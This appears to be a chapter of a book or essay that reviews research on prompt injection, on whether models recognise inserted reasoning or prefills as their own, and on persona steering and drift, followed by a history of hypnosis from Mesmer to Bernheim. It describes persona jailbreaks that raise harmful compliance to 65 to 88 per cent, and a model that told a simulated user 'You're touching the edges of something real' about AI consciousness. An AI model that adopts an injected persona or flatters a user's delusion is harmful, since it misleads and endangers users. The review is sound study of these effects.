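Models seem to be especially bad at recognising reasoning as their own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open models finished reasoning and warned them that someone might have altered it. In half the cases, the researchers had removed the second half, added an irrelevant step, or replaced all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. The models' accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

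The models were also about as good at detecting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that any success came from a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step, the models found it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases on one set of questions. They almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step was missing. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models because outsiders cannot edit those models' reasoning.

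*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested ten open models with replies that an attacker had begun for them. On average, the models claimed they had intended these replies 27.3 per cent of the time, and none could reliably recognise them as the result of an attack. When models did recognise them, much of their success came from reasoning about safety and refusal. A model may therefore disown a harmful reply because it is harmful, without detecting that someone else began it.

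These results partly agree with the work on role probes. In both, the label mattered less than how well the text fitted what the model would produce. In the probe experiments, text that sounded like the model's reasoning registered as reasoning even when it was labelled as the user's. In Lindsey's experiment, the word "bread" was labelled as the assistant's, and the model still disowned it. A model may therefore treat inserted text as its own if it fits well, though it can sometimes reject text that fits badly.

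### A false sender or no sender

This evidence supports the outside-instruction view for ordinary injected commands. The agent was more likely to comply when it registered the command as the user's, which suggests that it responded to an apparent sender. Similarly, the restaurant managers who obeyed a caller posing as a police officer were following an instruction, although they were wrong about who gave it.

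This interpretation assumes that a high user score represents a sender. But post-training also teaches a model to act on the user's text, so the score might reflect only a readiness to act, and not who is asking. In that case, "trigger" would be a better word than "instruct". Researchers could test this by having a user ask the model to translate some commands. The commands would come from the user, but the model should not carry them out. If their user score stayed high while the model only translated them, the score would be more likely to represent a source.

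Text that registers as the model's own reasoning is a harder case for the outside-instruction view. Suppose someone adds "cancel the insurance" to your to-do list in a good imitation of your handwriting. You may cancel it, but you are not acting on anyone else's authority, because you take the note as a record of your own decision rather than an instruction from outside. The forger still caused the cancellation and is to blame for it.

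The same applies to a model that mistakes inserted text for its own reasoning. Its developers trained it to act on the conclusions of its reasoning, and the text triggers that disposition. The text still came from outside, and the surrounding software can record this, but the model does not register it. Laboratory studies of hypnosis raise a related question about how far people still monitor what is happening when a suggested action seems to occur by itself.

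It is not yet clear how often language models make this mistake. The 85 per cent reasoning score under the user label came from a single conversation in one small model. Opus 4.5 can disown some inserted reasoning, which suggests that training can enable a model to distinguish, at least partly, between its own text and other people's. If so, one model could recognize an inserted passage as foreign while another mistakes it for its own, and the passage's author could not control which happens.

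A text might also influence a model without containing a command or pretending to come from anyone. Ye and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the enthusiastic tone of a product page could carry over into an agent's persona and make it more likely to recommend the product. This effect would depend on how easily a prompt can change the model's persona.

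## How far a prompt can change a model's persona

If reading an enthusiastic product page made an agent more enthusiastic, the page would have changed the agent's persona without giving an instruction. A prompt can change some parts of a persona more easily than others. If a user asks a model to play a ship's surgeon from 1800, it will adopt the surgeon's manner almost at once. It may also express different values, such as approval of flogging. Getting better medical answers this way is much harder, because the prompt would have to change the model's ability.

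### How many examples a persona needs

Stated values are fairly easy to measure with a questionnaire. Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a certain statement was something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model could answer only "yes" or "no". The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions in each set, so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

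The prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sets of examples and averaged the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to the new question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. As the number of examples grew, the probability typically rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off close to 100 per cent.

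The researchers also used activation steering. To find a direction for a persona, they subtracted the average activations for the opposite answers from the average for the persona's answers. They then added a multiple of this direction at one layer while the model processed the prompt. A positive multiple pushed the model towards the persona and a negative one away from it.

One equation describes both methods:

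log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds compare the persona's answer with the alternative. At zero the two are equally likely, and the ordinary logistic function converts any other value into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The term b is the log-odds that the model gives the persona's answer with no examples and no steering. If b is strongly negative, the model almost never gives that answer without them.

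The last term is the contribution of the examples. N is their number, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly their effect diminishes. If α were zero, every example would add the same amount, as in the earlier calculation about reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because previous studies had found that later examples add less, not because it follows from Bayes' rule.

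The remaining term, a·m, is the effect of steering, where m is its strength and a converts that strength into log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a concept depend on how far the activation vector v points in the concept's direction, d. Adding m·d to the vector changes this quantity as follows:

(v + m·d)·d = v·d + m‖d‖²

The increase, m‖d‖², doesn't depend on v, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as changing a concept's prior probability, and examples as adding evidence for it.

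This example uses invented values, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, to show how the terms combine. With these values, N examples contribute the square root of N. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

| Examples | b = −4 | b = −8 | b = −4, with steering worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 2% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% | 99.8% |

The persona becomes the likelier one when the log-odds pass zero. The number of examples at that point, N*, is:

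N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented numbers, N* is 16 when b is −4 and 64 when b is −8, so doubling the model's initial resistance quadruples the number of examples needed. When b is −4, steering worth 2 reduces the number needed from 16 to 4.

In this case, steering adds 2 to the log-odds, as do the first four examples. But unlike those examples, steering does not reduce how much later examples add. Four examples after steering therefore bring the probability to 50 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for eight examples without steering.

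Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. They left out the results for some steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the omitted results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, it was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The equation also worked for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98, but this model began to match the personas after only a few examples.

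The test was easier than these correlations suggest. It checked the equation's predictions at new steering strengths, but only for personas whose other results were already in the fit. It did not check whether the equation could predict how many examples a new persona would need. A smooth S-shaped curve is also fairly easy to fit with four adjustable numbers. The crossover points are more informative, because small errors in the curve can move them a long way.

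Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so their results can't show whether a model would fail to adopt other personas no matter how many examples it was given. Steering also had limits, since very strong steering in either direction pushed the answers towards chance.

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence that a model has adopted a whole character. A model could produce the psychopathic answers by following a rule such as "give the answer most people would disapprove of". The study did not test whether a model that gave these answers would also treat a user ruthlessly.

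### Directions for traits and characters

Researchers have also looked for directions that affect a model's conduct and manner in open-ended replies. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, each of which represents a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method can extract a vector from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares activations from two contrasting groups of examples:

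persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding the vector during use strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor the model's character without changing it, by measuring how far its activations point along the vector. Other researchers have extracted a pair of vectors for each of the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality, such as extraversion, and combined them to adjust several traits at once.

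*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from traits to whole characters. The researchers told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used another language model to identify the replies that expressed the role, then averaged the activations over those replies.

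Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as a bard or a ghost to ones such as a reviewer or a consultant. The models' default persona was very close to the consultant's end. They subtracted the average for fully played roles from the average for the default persona and called the result the Assistant Axis.

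Ordinary role prompts often failed to replace this default. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it still identified itself as Qwen, a language model. When they also steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. With stronger steering, it said that it prayed to "the god of the code".

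Other prompts changed the models' behaviour much more. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign a persona likely to help with a harmful request, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful responses to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the same questions came without a persona. Steering the models towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful responses. The steered models usually still answered, but with harmless suggestions, such as a boycott instead of sabotage.

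Moving away from the Assistant does not always make a model dangerous. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies as the demon. Across all the roles and models, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52.

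### Drift during a conversation

A persona can also change without anyone asking it to. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models, which had no system prompt. The three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked about emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or discussed the nature of AI.

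In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that it had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that its family was worried. Qwen, which had been cautious at first, told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". The user had pressed Qwen to admit to some inner awareness but had not asked it to adopt another character.

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest user message, rather than building up gradually over many turns as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The message itself, however, depended on the earlier conversation.

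The same effect could bring a model back to its Assistant persona. One jailbreak prompt instructed Qwen to act as a broker who helps clients with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while ordinary requests for explanations moved it closer. After giving several explanations, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

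This need not conflict with the questionnaire study, where evidence accumulated over many examples, because every example in that study pointed towards the same persona. In a conversation, messages can be evidence for different characters, as when a request for a checklist follows a confession of loneliness. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' equation depends only on the number of examples, so it does not give recent messages more weight than old ones.

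A persona assigned by a prompt can also drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. According to Lu and colleagues, Li's group attributed this to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. A persona described only once, at the start, may therefore fade.

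The finding that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on long sessions in which an agent writes software. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Drift began almost immediately in some models and only after tens of steps in others, and one model hardly changed. Condensing the earlier part of the session did not reliably reset the persona, but a single message designed to restore the Assistant's usual manner largely succeeded.

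Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by changing activations instead of the prompt. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis, τ. For an activation vector h and an axis v of length one, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the position h·v is already above τ, the rule does nothing. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. The researchers applied the rule at several layers at once in Qwen and Llama. Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the models did no worse overall on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In the repeated conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

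The users in all these conversations were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable available or used separate reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence that the Assistant persona can be unstable than of how often real users encounter this instability.

### Expert roles and accuracy

The most common reason to give a chatbot a persona is to get a better answer. Many prompting guides advise users to begin with a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". If this line made the model better at cardiology, a prompt could change the model's ability as well as its manner.

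The newest large test showed no such improvement. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 4,488 questions from nine sets of science problems whose answers a program could check. The model answered each question with five different system prompts: a statement that it was a helpful assistant, a single sentence giving it the relevant profession, a full profile of that profession (typically about 2,500 words on its methods, tools and common mistakes), a general guide to scientific rigour, and a full profile of an unrelated profession.

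Telling the model that it was the right kind of scientist made almost no difference to its accuracy. Accuracy with the full profile averaged 0.6 percentage points lower than with the helpful-assistant prompt, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. It was also 0.5 points lower than with the single sentence and 0.3 points lower than with the profile of the wrong profession. Kassis works for K-Dense, which publishes the profiles, so the result was not in his employer's interest.

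Kassis also tested agents on 60 bioinformatics problems, three times each with each prompt. Agents with a profile solved 46.7 per cent, and those without one solved 56.7 per cent. But the agents with a profile had to process its long text again at every step, and they reached the limits on text or time more often. In the first round, agents that finished within the limits solved about 88 per cent, with or without a profile. This comparison is not completely fair, because the profile affected which agents finished.

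Some older and smaller models did much worse in an expert role. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Phi-3 Mini answered 48 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly when asked directly, but only 26.5 per cent when told to respond as a practising physician. The physician prompt was also the worst of the prompt styles tested across the other models and question sets.

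Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a smaller loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one case, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when given the persona of a mathematician. The researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation directly.

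Some evidence suggests that expert personas can help. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37 per cent of the tasks when its persona was an expert in the specific branch of the subject each question came from.

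However, irrelevant details could also change accuracy. Giving a persona only a name or a favourite colour lowered a score by almost 30 points in the worst case. More education or closer specialisation sometimes helped, but often had no consistent effect. If a model took on an expert's competence, its accuracy should depend more on the persona's education than on the persona's favourite colour.

An expert role changes the manner of an answer more reliably than its accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had another model score the answers out of five. Compared with no role, their best method of choosing an expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The role slightly improved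 answers to requests for advice, especially on medicine and psychology, where caution and structure are useful, but it made explanations of concepts slightly worse.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a more serious drawback. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and gave them to eight models with and without the role. Most models' answers had more expert depth with the role, even after the researchers controlled for length. But every model got worse at following explicit rules, such as a word limit or a required final phrase. The loss ranged from 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B.

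In one example from Ji and colleagues, a model was asked to write a guideline on heart failure without commas and with the title inside double angle brackets. When given the role of a cardiologist, the model added clinical detail but began with an ordinary heading. A plausible explanation on the activation view is that the role makes the whole style of real clinical guidelines more likely, including the ordinary headings and commas that the user ruled out. If the role were just another instruction, we would expect the model to follow it along with the others, since they do not conflict. But adding text to a prompt might also distract a model from its other rules, and Ji and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

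Ji and colleagues also report that models given a role added more unsupported details, such as references and statistics. The effect was small. Six of the eight models did worse, but none by more than 2.5 points, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. But seven models scored higher for correct statements about the subject. This does not necessarily contradict Kassis's result, because a language model checked the open-ended answers against a list, and a more thorough answer can satisfy more items without the model knowing more.

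When a role lowered accuracy, the model still had the knowledge, since the same weights gave better answers without the role. The role had masked an ability, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. None of these tests shows a role supplying knowledge that was missing from the weights. The activation view predicts this, but it is not much of a problem for the outside-instruction view, because an instruction can make a model use knowledge without supplying it. A textbook in the prompt might improve the model's answers more than a role does, as the Kalamang materials improved translation.

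A comparison by Hu and colleagues is more useful for separating the views. They gave models the persona of a safety monitor and measured how often the models refused harmful requests. On one set of jailbreaks, the persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. But two models further trained on another model's reasoning never refused, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues believe this further training had destroyed the models' earlier safety training. If so, the persona could strengthen a tendency to refuse that training had left in a model, but could not create one.

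### Was the persona there before the prompt?

Work on steering seems to directly support the activation view. A prompt can make a model act like a jester, and adding a direction to its activations can do much the same. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the effects of the two methods add up. These results could mean that each persona was already in the model, and that a prompt is just one way to switch it on.

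The evidence supports part of this conclusion. One set of log-odds predicts the combined effect of examples and steering well, and there would be no particular reason to expect this if the two affected behaviour through unrelated mechanisms. A shared mechanism inside the model is a good explanation, though a correlation in behaviour does not prove it.

But a shared route would not show that the model had the persona before the prompt. Lu and colleagues found the direction for each role by prompting the model to play that role and recording its activations. The jester direction is therefore evidence of how the model represents a jester when prompted to play one, but not that it had any tendency to be one beforehand. Similarly, a brain recording of an actor playing Macbeth might contain a pattern that distinguishes Macbeth from Hamlet, but it would not be evidence that the actor wanted to kill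 anyone.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task in which sentences about finance carried the wrong labels, with "positive", "negative" and "neutral" switched according to a fixed rule. They extracted a steering direction for the switched labels, and the same equation predicted Llama's answers with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers had imposed this labelling, so it is hard to see it as part of the model's character. The equation therefore fits an arbitrary rule nearly as well as it fits a persona, and a good fit doesn't show which of the two a prompt has produced.

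Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis of roles on the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, and found nearly the same main directions. This suggests that pre-training had already taught the model how characters differ, which a defender of the activation view could cite as support. However, the pre-trained version only processed replies generated by the post-trained version, and a model can distinguish how characters talk without being disposed to talk like any of them.

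Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the pre-trained models wrote the text themselves. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer versions that had only been pre-trained as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This is evidence that the Assistant draws on characters learned in pre-training, as the persona selection model proposes. But the experiment tested only the default persona, so the result may not hold for every character a user might describe.

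Steering also raises a problem for the idea that an activated persona is the model's own doing. When researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, they choose the direction and its strength, and the model has no instruction to consider or refuse. This looks more like outside control than almost any prompt does. If prompts work through the same mechanism, that supports saying that the prompt's author controls the model as much as it supports saying that the model expresses itself.

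The starting tendency b is a better guide to how far a persona was already the model's own than the shared direction is. In the invented case, a model that adopts a persona only after 64 examples was much less disposed towards it than one that adopts it after 16, even if both end up giving the same answers. But b measures only how likely the model is to give the persona's answers at the start, and it might give them for reasons other than a disposition towards the persona.

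The differences between models are stronger evidence for the activation view. In Ji and colleagues' study, the roles raised the score for expert depth by almost 20 points in most of the Qwen models but barely changed it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the questionnaire study, the larger Llama matched a persona after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed many more. The models in each study received the same kinds of prompt, so the prompt alone does not determine how fully a model adopts a persona.

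## Early theories of hypnosis, from Mesmer to Bernheim

The first theory of what we now call hypnosis put the cause outside the patient. Franz Anton Mesmer, a German physician who moved to Paris in 1778, held that an invisible fluid filled the universe and acted on the nerves, an effect he called animal magnetism. He claimed that mirrors could reflect the fluid, sound could carry it, and a trained operator could store it and direct it into a sick person. He could explain almost any failure, because he also held that some people were more sensitive than others and that a few blocked the effect on those near them just by being present.

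### The blind trials of 1784

In March 1784 Louis XVI appointed four physicians and five members of the Royal Academy of Sciences, including Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to investigate animal magnetism. Mesmer refused to deal with them, but his pupil Deslon agreed to demonstrate the treatment. The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism's *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*, which appeared in English in 1785, describes what the commission saw and how it tested the treatment.

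Deslon's patients sat around a covered oak tub with a cord linking their bodies. They held iron rods from the tub against the parts that hurt, while someone played the piano. Some felt nothing, some coughed or sweated, and some had convulsions, known as crises, that could last more than three hours. The commissioners found nothing electric or magnetic in the tub. They declined to judge the treatment by its cures, since many patients recover without treatment, and they noted that Mesmer himself had once rejected cures as proof. They underwent the treatment themselves, for two and a half hours a week, and felt nothing they could attribute to it.

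They then separated what the operator did from what the subject believed. The table gives their main trials.

| Subject | Subject's belief | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman, blindfolded | Treatment was under way | None | Heat, and pain in her eyes and ears |
| A boy of twelve, blindfolded | One of the trees in an orchard was magnetised | Deslon had magnetised a tree that the boy did not touch | The boy fainted at the fourth ordinary tree |
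| Dame P., blindfolded | Deslon was treating her | None | Shuddering after three minutes, then a crisis |
| Mademoiselle B. | Deslon was treating her from behind a door | None | A crisis in the third minute |
| Mademoiselle B., on another day | She had come about some sewing | Half an hour of treatment through a paper screen | No effect |
| Mademoiselle B., just afterwards | Treatment was under way | Twelve minutes of open treatment | A crisis |

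Deslon himself had chosen the boy as highly sensitive to magnetism. He explained the result by saying that all trees are naturally somewhat magnetic and that his presence had strengthened their magnetism. The commissioners replied that no sensitive person could then risk a walk in a garden. In Mademoiselle B.'s last trial, the operator even pointed his hands in a direction that should have had no effect by Deslon's rules.

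Dame P. had a crisis in Lavoisier's anteroom merely because she knew she was about to see Deslon. She had another when the commissioners showed her ordinary china basins, but then drank calmly from one that Deslon had magnetised and said she felt much better.

The commissioners ran many more trials of this kind on other people, and again the effects appeared when the subjects believed that someone was magnetising them, whether or not anyone was. The commissioners could not be sure that every subject was sincere, and they suspected that some poorer patients, whom they had paid, wanted to please them. But this hardly weakens the case against the fluid, because someone who was pretending would also react when they thought they were being magnetised.

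The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist. They attributed the crises mainly to imagination, helped by pressure on the abdomen and the tendency to imitate other patients. This explanation moved much of the cause into the subject but left the operator with considerable influence. The commissioners had seen a word or a look from him rouse patients who seemed deeply drowsy. One commissioner ended Mademoiselle B.'s last crisis within three minutes by announcing that it was time to stop.

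Deslon conceded to the commissioners that animal magnetism might be only the imagination, but said that a physician who could direct the imagination would have a valuable remedy. The commissioners agreed that hope helps sick people recover, but considered repeated convulsions dangerous.

### Puységur, Faria and Braid

In the same year, the Marquis de Puységur, a pupil of Mesmer, magnetised a young peasant named Victor Race on his estate at Buzancy. Race fell into a quiet sleep, without convulsions, in which he talked and followed directions. Afterwards he remembered nothing. Puységur called this state artificial somnambulism, after natural sleepwalking. He still believed in a fluid but thought the magnetiser's will set it in motion, so he continued to attribute the power to the operator. The new symptoms were hard for the theory to explain, since the same fluid had supposedly caused fits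 in Paris and calm conversation at Buzancy.

The Abbé Faria, a priest from Goa who gave public demonstrations in Paris from 1813, rejected both the fluid and the magnetiser's will as causes. He had people sit down and think of sleep, then ordered them to sleep. In a book published in 1819, he argued that the cause lay in the subject, and that no operator could produce the state in someone who lacked the natural disposition for it. He attributed this disposition partly to thin blood, an explanation that has not lasted, but Bernheim credits him in *Suggestive Therapeutics* with the idea of suggestion, meaning a communication that leads a person to an experience or action that seems to happen by itself.

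James Braid, a Scottish surgeon in Manchester, saw a travelling magnetiser perform in 1841 and noticed that a subject could not open his eyes. He suspected that staring had tired them. At home he asked his wife, a friend and a manservant to gaze steadily at an object, and all three soon fell into a sleep-like state without any of the magnetiser's gestures. In *Neurypnology* (1843), the book that made "hypnotism" a familiar word, Braid attributed the state to the effects of fixed attention on the nervous system. He later gave the mind a larger role, and argued that a single dominant idea took hold of a person whose attention was concentrated.

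Braid had told the manservant to watch over a chemical preparation. If that account is right, the man fell asleep without expecting to, which would be hard to explain by imagination alone. But a servant sitting still in the evening and staring at one spot may have just dozed off.

### Charcot's three stages

Hypnosis regained its standing in French science through Jean-Martin Charcot, a famous neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. Gondra (2012), in *Alucinaciones, transfer y polarización*, a history of the experiments there, summarises the theory that Charcot presented to the Academy of Sciences in 1882. In its complete form, Charcot said, hypnosis occurred only in people with severe hysteria, a diagnosis that then covered fits, paralyses and loss of feeling. It had three states:

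- In catalepsy, the patient's limbs stayed wherever someone placed them. A sudden noise or a bright light could bring this on.
- In lethargy, the limbs were limp, but stimulating the skin made the muscles contract painfully. Closing a cataleptic patient's eyes produced this state, and opening them again restored catalepsy.
- In somnambulism, the patient's senses were sharp and the patient readily accepted suggestions. The operator could produce this state by rubbing the top of the patient's head.

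On this theory, the subject's diseased nervous system caused hypnosis, and the operator only supplied the right physical stimulus. The muscular signs seemed impossible to fake, so they also appealed to investigators who feared fraud. Freud (1893), in *Charcot*, writes that Charcot's reputation ended all doubt that hypnotic phenomena were real.

Charcot's choice of patients made the theory hard to correct. *1882*, a short history of his school, quotes his 1889 explanation that a first attempt at hypnosis could bring on hysteria, so he hypnotised only people who were plainly hysterical already. He therefore could not find out how healthy people responded.

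Physicians at Nancy, in eastern France, were hypnotising people of all kinds. Ambroise-Auguste Liébeault had treated mostly poor patients there for more than twenty-five years, while other doctors ridiculed or ignored him. Hippolyte Bernheim, a professor of medicine there, began experimenting in 1882 as a sceptic and soon adopted Liébeault's methods. Bernheim reports that he had hypnotised several hundred people and Liébeault more than six thousand, and that neither had found Charcot's stages. At Nancy, telling subjects what would happen was enough to make it happen, and rubbing their heads or opening their eyes made no difference.

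Bernheim had seen all three stages in only one person, a young woman who had spent three years at the Salpêtrière. He concluded that she had learned them by imitating other patients and from the way the staff handled her. He also pointed out that the Paris school itself had counted only about a dozen complete cases at the hospital in ten years.

### Magnets and learned symptoms

The sharpest test of the two theories used magnets. Alfred Binet, who later devised an intelligence test, and the physician Charles Féré reported that a magnet could move a paralysis or a posture from one side of a hypnotised patient to the other. According to Gondra, they hid the magnets under cloth and found that a wooden imitation had no effect. They also thought that patients in lethargy and catalepsy were unconscious and that nothing said in the room could therefore influence them.

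Bernheim tried to repeat the result with a nurse who had never seen such an experiment. He fixed her left arm in a raised position and held a magnet against her right arm for eight minutes, without effect. Then he told a colleague, in her hearing, that the right arm would rise and the left would fall, and within a minute they did. The transfer then also occurred when he replaced the magnet with a knife, a pencil, a bottle or nothing. The next day a patient who had only watched showed the same transfer, although nobody had said anything to her.

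Subjects could also pick up clues that the experimenters had overlooked. Bernheim and a colleague told a young woman that she would see one half of a white disc as red and the other as yellow. When they secretly turned the disc, she still pointed to the correct halves, as if the colours were really there. Then they noticed an opening with a seam in the middle of the card. After they removed this clue, she could only guess.

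Joseph Delboeuf, a Belgian psychologist, went to the Salpêtrière in December 1885 to see the magnets for himself. Back in Liège he began to hypnotise people. Gondra reports that Delboeuf found real magnets did nothing unless the subject had some indication of what to expect, while false ones could cause contractures if the subject expected them. Delboeuf then worked with two healthy sisters from the country. One was easy to hypnotise, and he used her as a model to get the other, who had resisted, to show behaviour typical of Charcot's three states. Three youths who had been violent under a stage magnetiser's hypnosis became calm after watching the sisters.

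Delboeuf thought that hypnotists and their subjects influenced each other. A hypnotist's first subjects might happen to behave in a certain way, and he would assume this behavior was characteristic of hypnosis. He would then expect it of later subjects, who would learn to produce it. The rival schools could each have arisen this way, and each would go on finding evidence for its own theory.

Binet answered that this showed only that example can change a subject's habits. To explain Charcot's results, Delboeuf would have to produce the muscular signs by suggestion in someone who knew nothing about them, and then show that nothing else had caused them in Paris. Delboeuf admitted that he could not do the first because he was no anatomist. His experiments therefore made it likely that patients learned much of the behaviour, but they did not account for every physical sign. In 1892, however, Binet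 himself named suggestion as one of the main causes of error in hypnosis research, and said it could distort the research without even a careful experimenter noticing. Binet and Féré had already warned readers of *Le magnétisme animal* that they wrote it in the atmosphere of the Salpêtrière.

One well-known story about Delboeuf's visit is less reliable. In 1889 he wrote that the experimenters had announced the expected results in front of the patients and had simply pulled a large horseshoe magnet from a pocket. Gondra points out that Delboeuf's 1886 report, written soon after the visit, was far more cautious. It describes informal demonstrations with two patients, which left him doubtful about the magnets. The 1889 version comes from a polemic, and Binet's own account of his precautions contradicts it.

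### How an idea becomes an act

To explain how a few words of suggestion could stiffen an arm, Bernheim began with ordinary life. A person who hears that there is a wasp on his forehead puts his hand to the spot before thinking. When Bernheim held his watch by its chain and imagined it moving in a circle, it began to do so, although he was trying to keep his hand still. He concluded that an idea tends to turn into the corresponding movement or sensation unless something stops it.

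The mind usually examines an idea before acting on it, and can reject it. Bernheim argued that in hypnosis the idea becomes an act too quickly for this check. When he told a subject "Your hand remains closed", the idea passed from the part of the brain that received the words to the part that controlled the hand, and the hand clenched before the subject's judgement could intervene. Similarly, words about an itching nose could revive the memory of an itch strongly enough to cause a sneeze.

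Bernheim rejected the view of Prosper Despine, another French physician, that a hypnotised person is an unconscious machine. Bernheim's subjects heard what he said, knew they were asleep and could often describe the experience afterwards. One man tried to stop his arms from revolving around each other by bringing his hands closer together so that they would collide. He thought he had succeeded, but then his hands sprang apart again, and the movement seemed to him to continue by itself.

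On this theory hypnosis is a heightened form of a normal capacity, and the operator mainly supplies the idea. Bernheim maintained that nobody could be hypnotised without the idea that it was going to happen. He also maintained that anyone who was unwilling and knew he was free to resist would succeed in resisting, except people who were afraid or believed in the operator's superior power. Circumstances also affected how deeply people were hypnotised. Liébeault found that a fifth or a sixth of subjects reached the deepest state, with no memory of it on waking. The proportion was sometimes half or more in Bernheim's hospital, where doctors had more authority over the patients and the patients saw one another respond.

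The mechanism is weakest when the hypnotist suggests that something will not happen. An idea of movement may set off a movement, but it is less clear how the idea of blindness could stop someone from seeing when the eye still responds to light. Bernheim conceded that these cases were harder to explain, and could only compare them to others in which one part of the nervous system shuts down another. Binet objected more broadly that if suggestion were the only cause, hypnosis would have no features except those the hypnotist happened to suggest.

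### Crimes under hypnosis

People had feared what an operator might do to a patient since the beginning of animal magnetism. Some copies of Bailly's *Rapport des commissaires chargés par le Roi de l'examen du magnétisme animal* (1784), the French original of the royal commission's report, contain a handwritten secret report to the king about the danger to morals. A century later, people asked whether a hypnotist could turn an honest person into a criminal.

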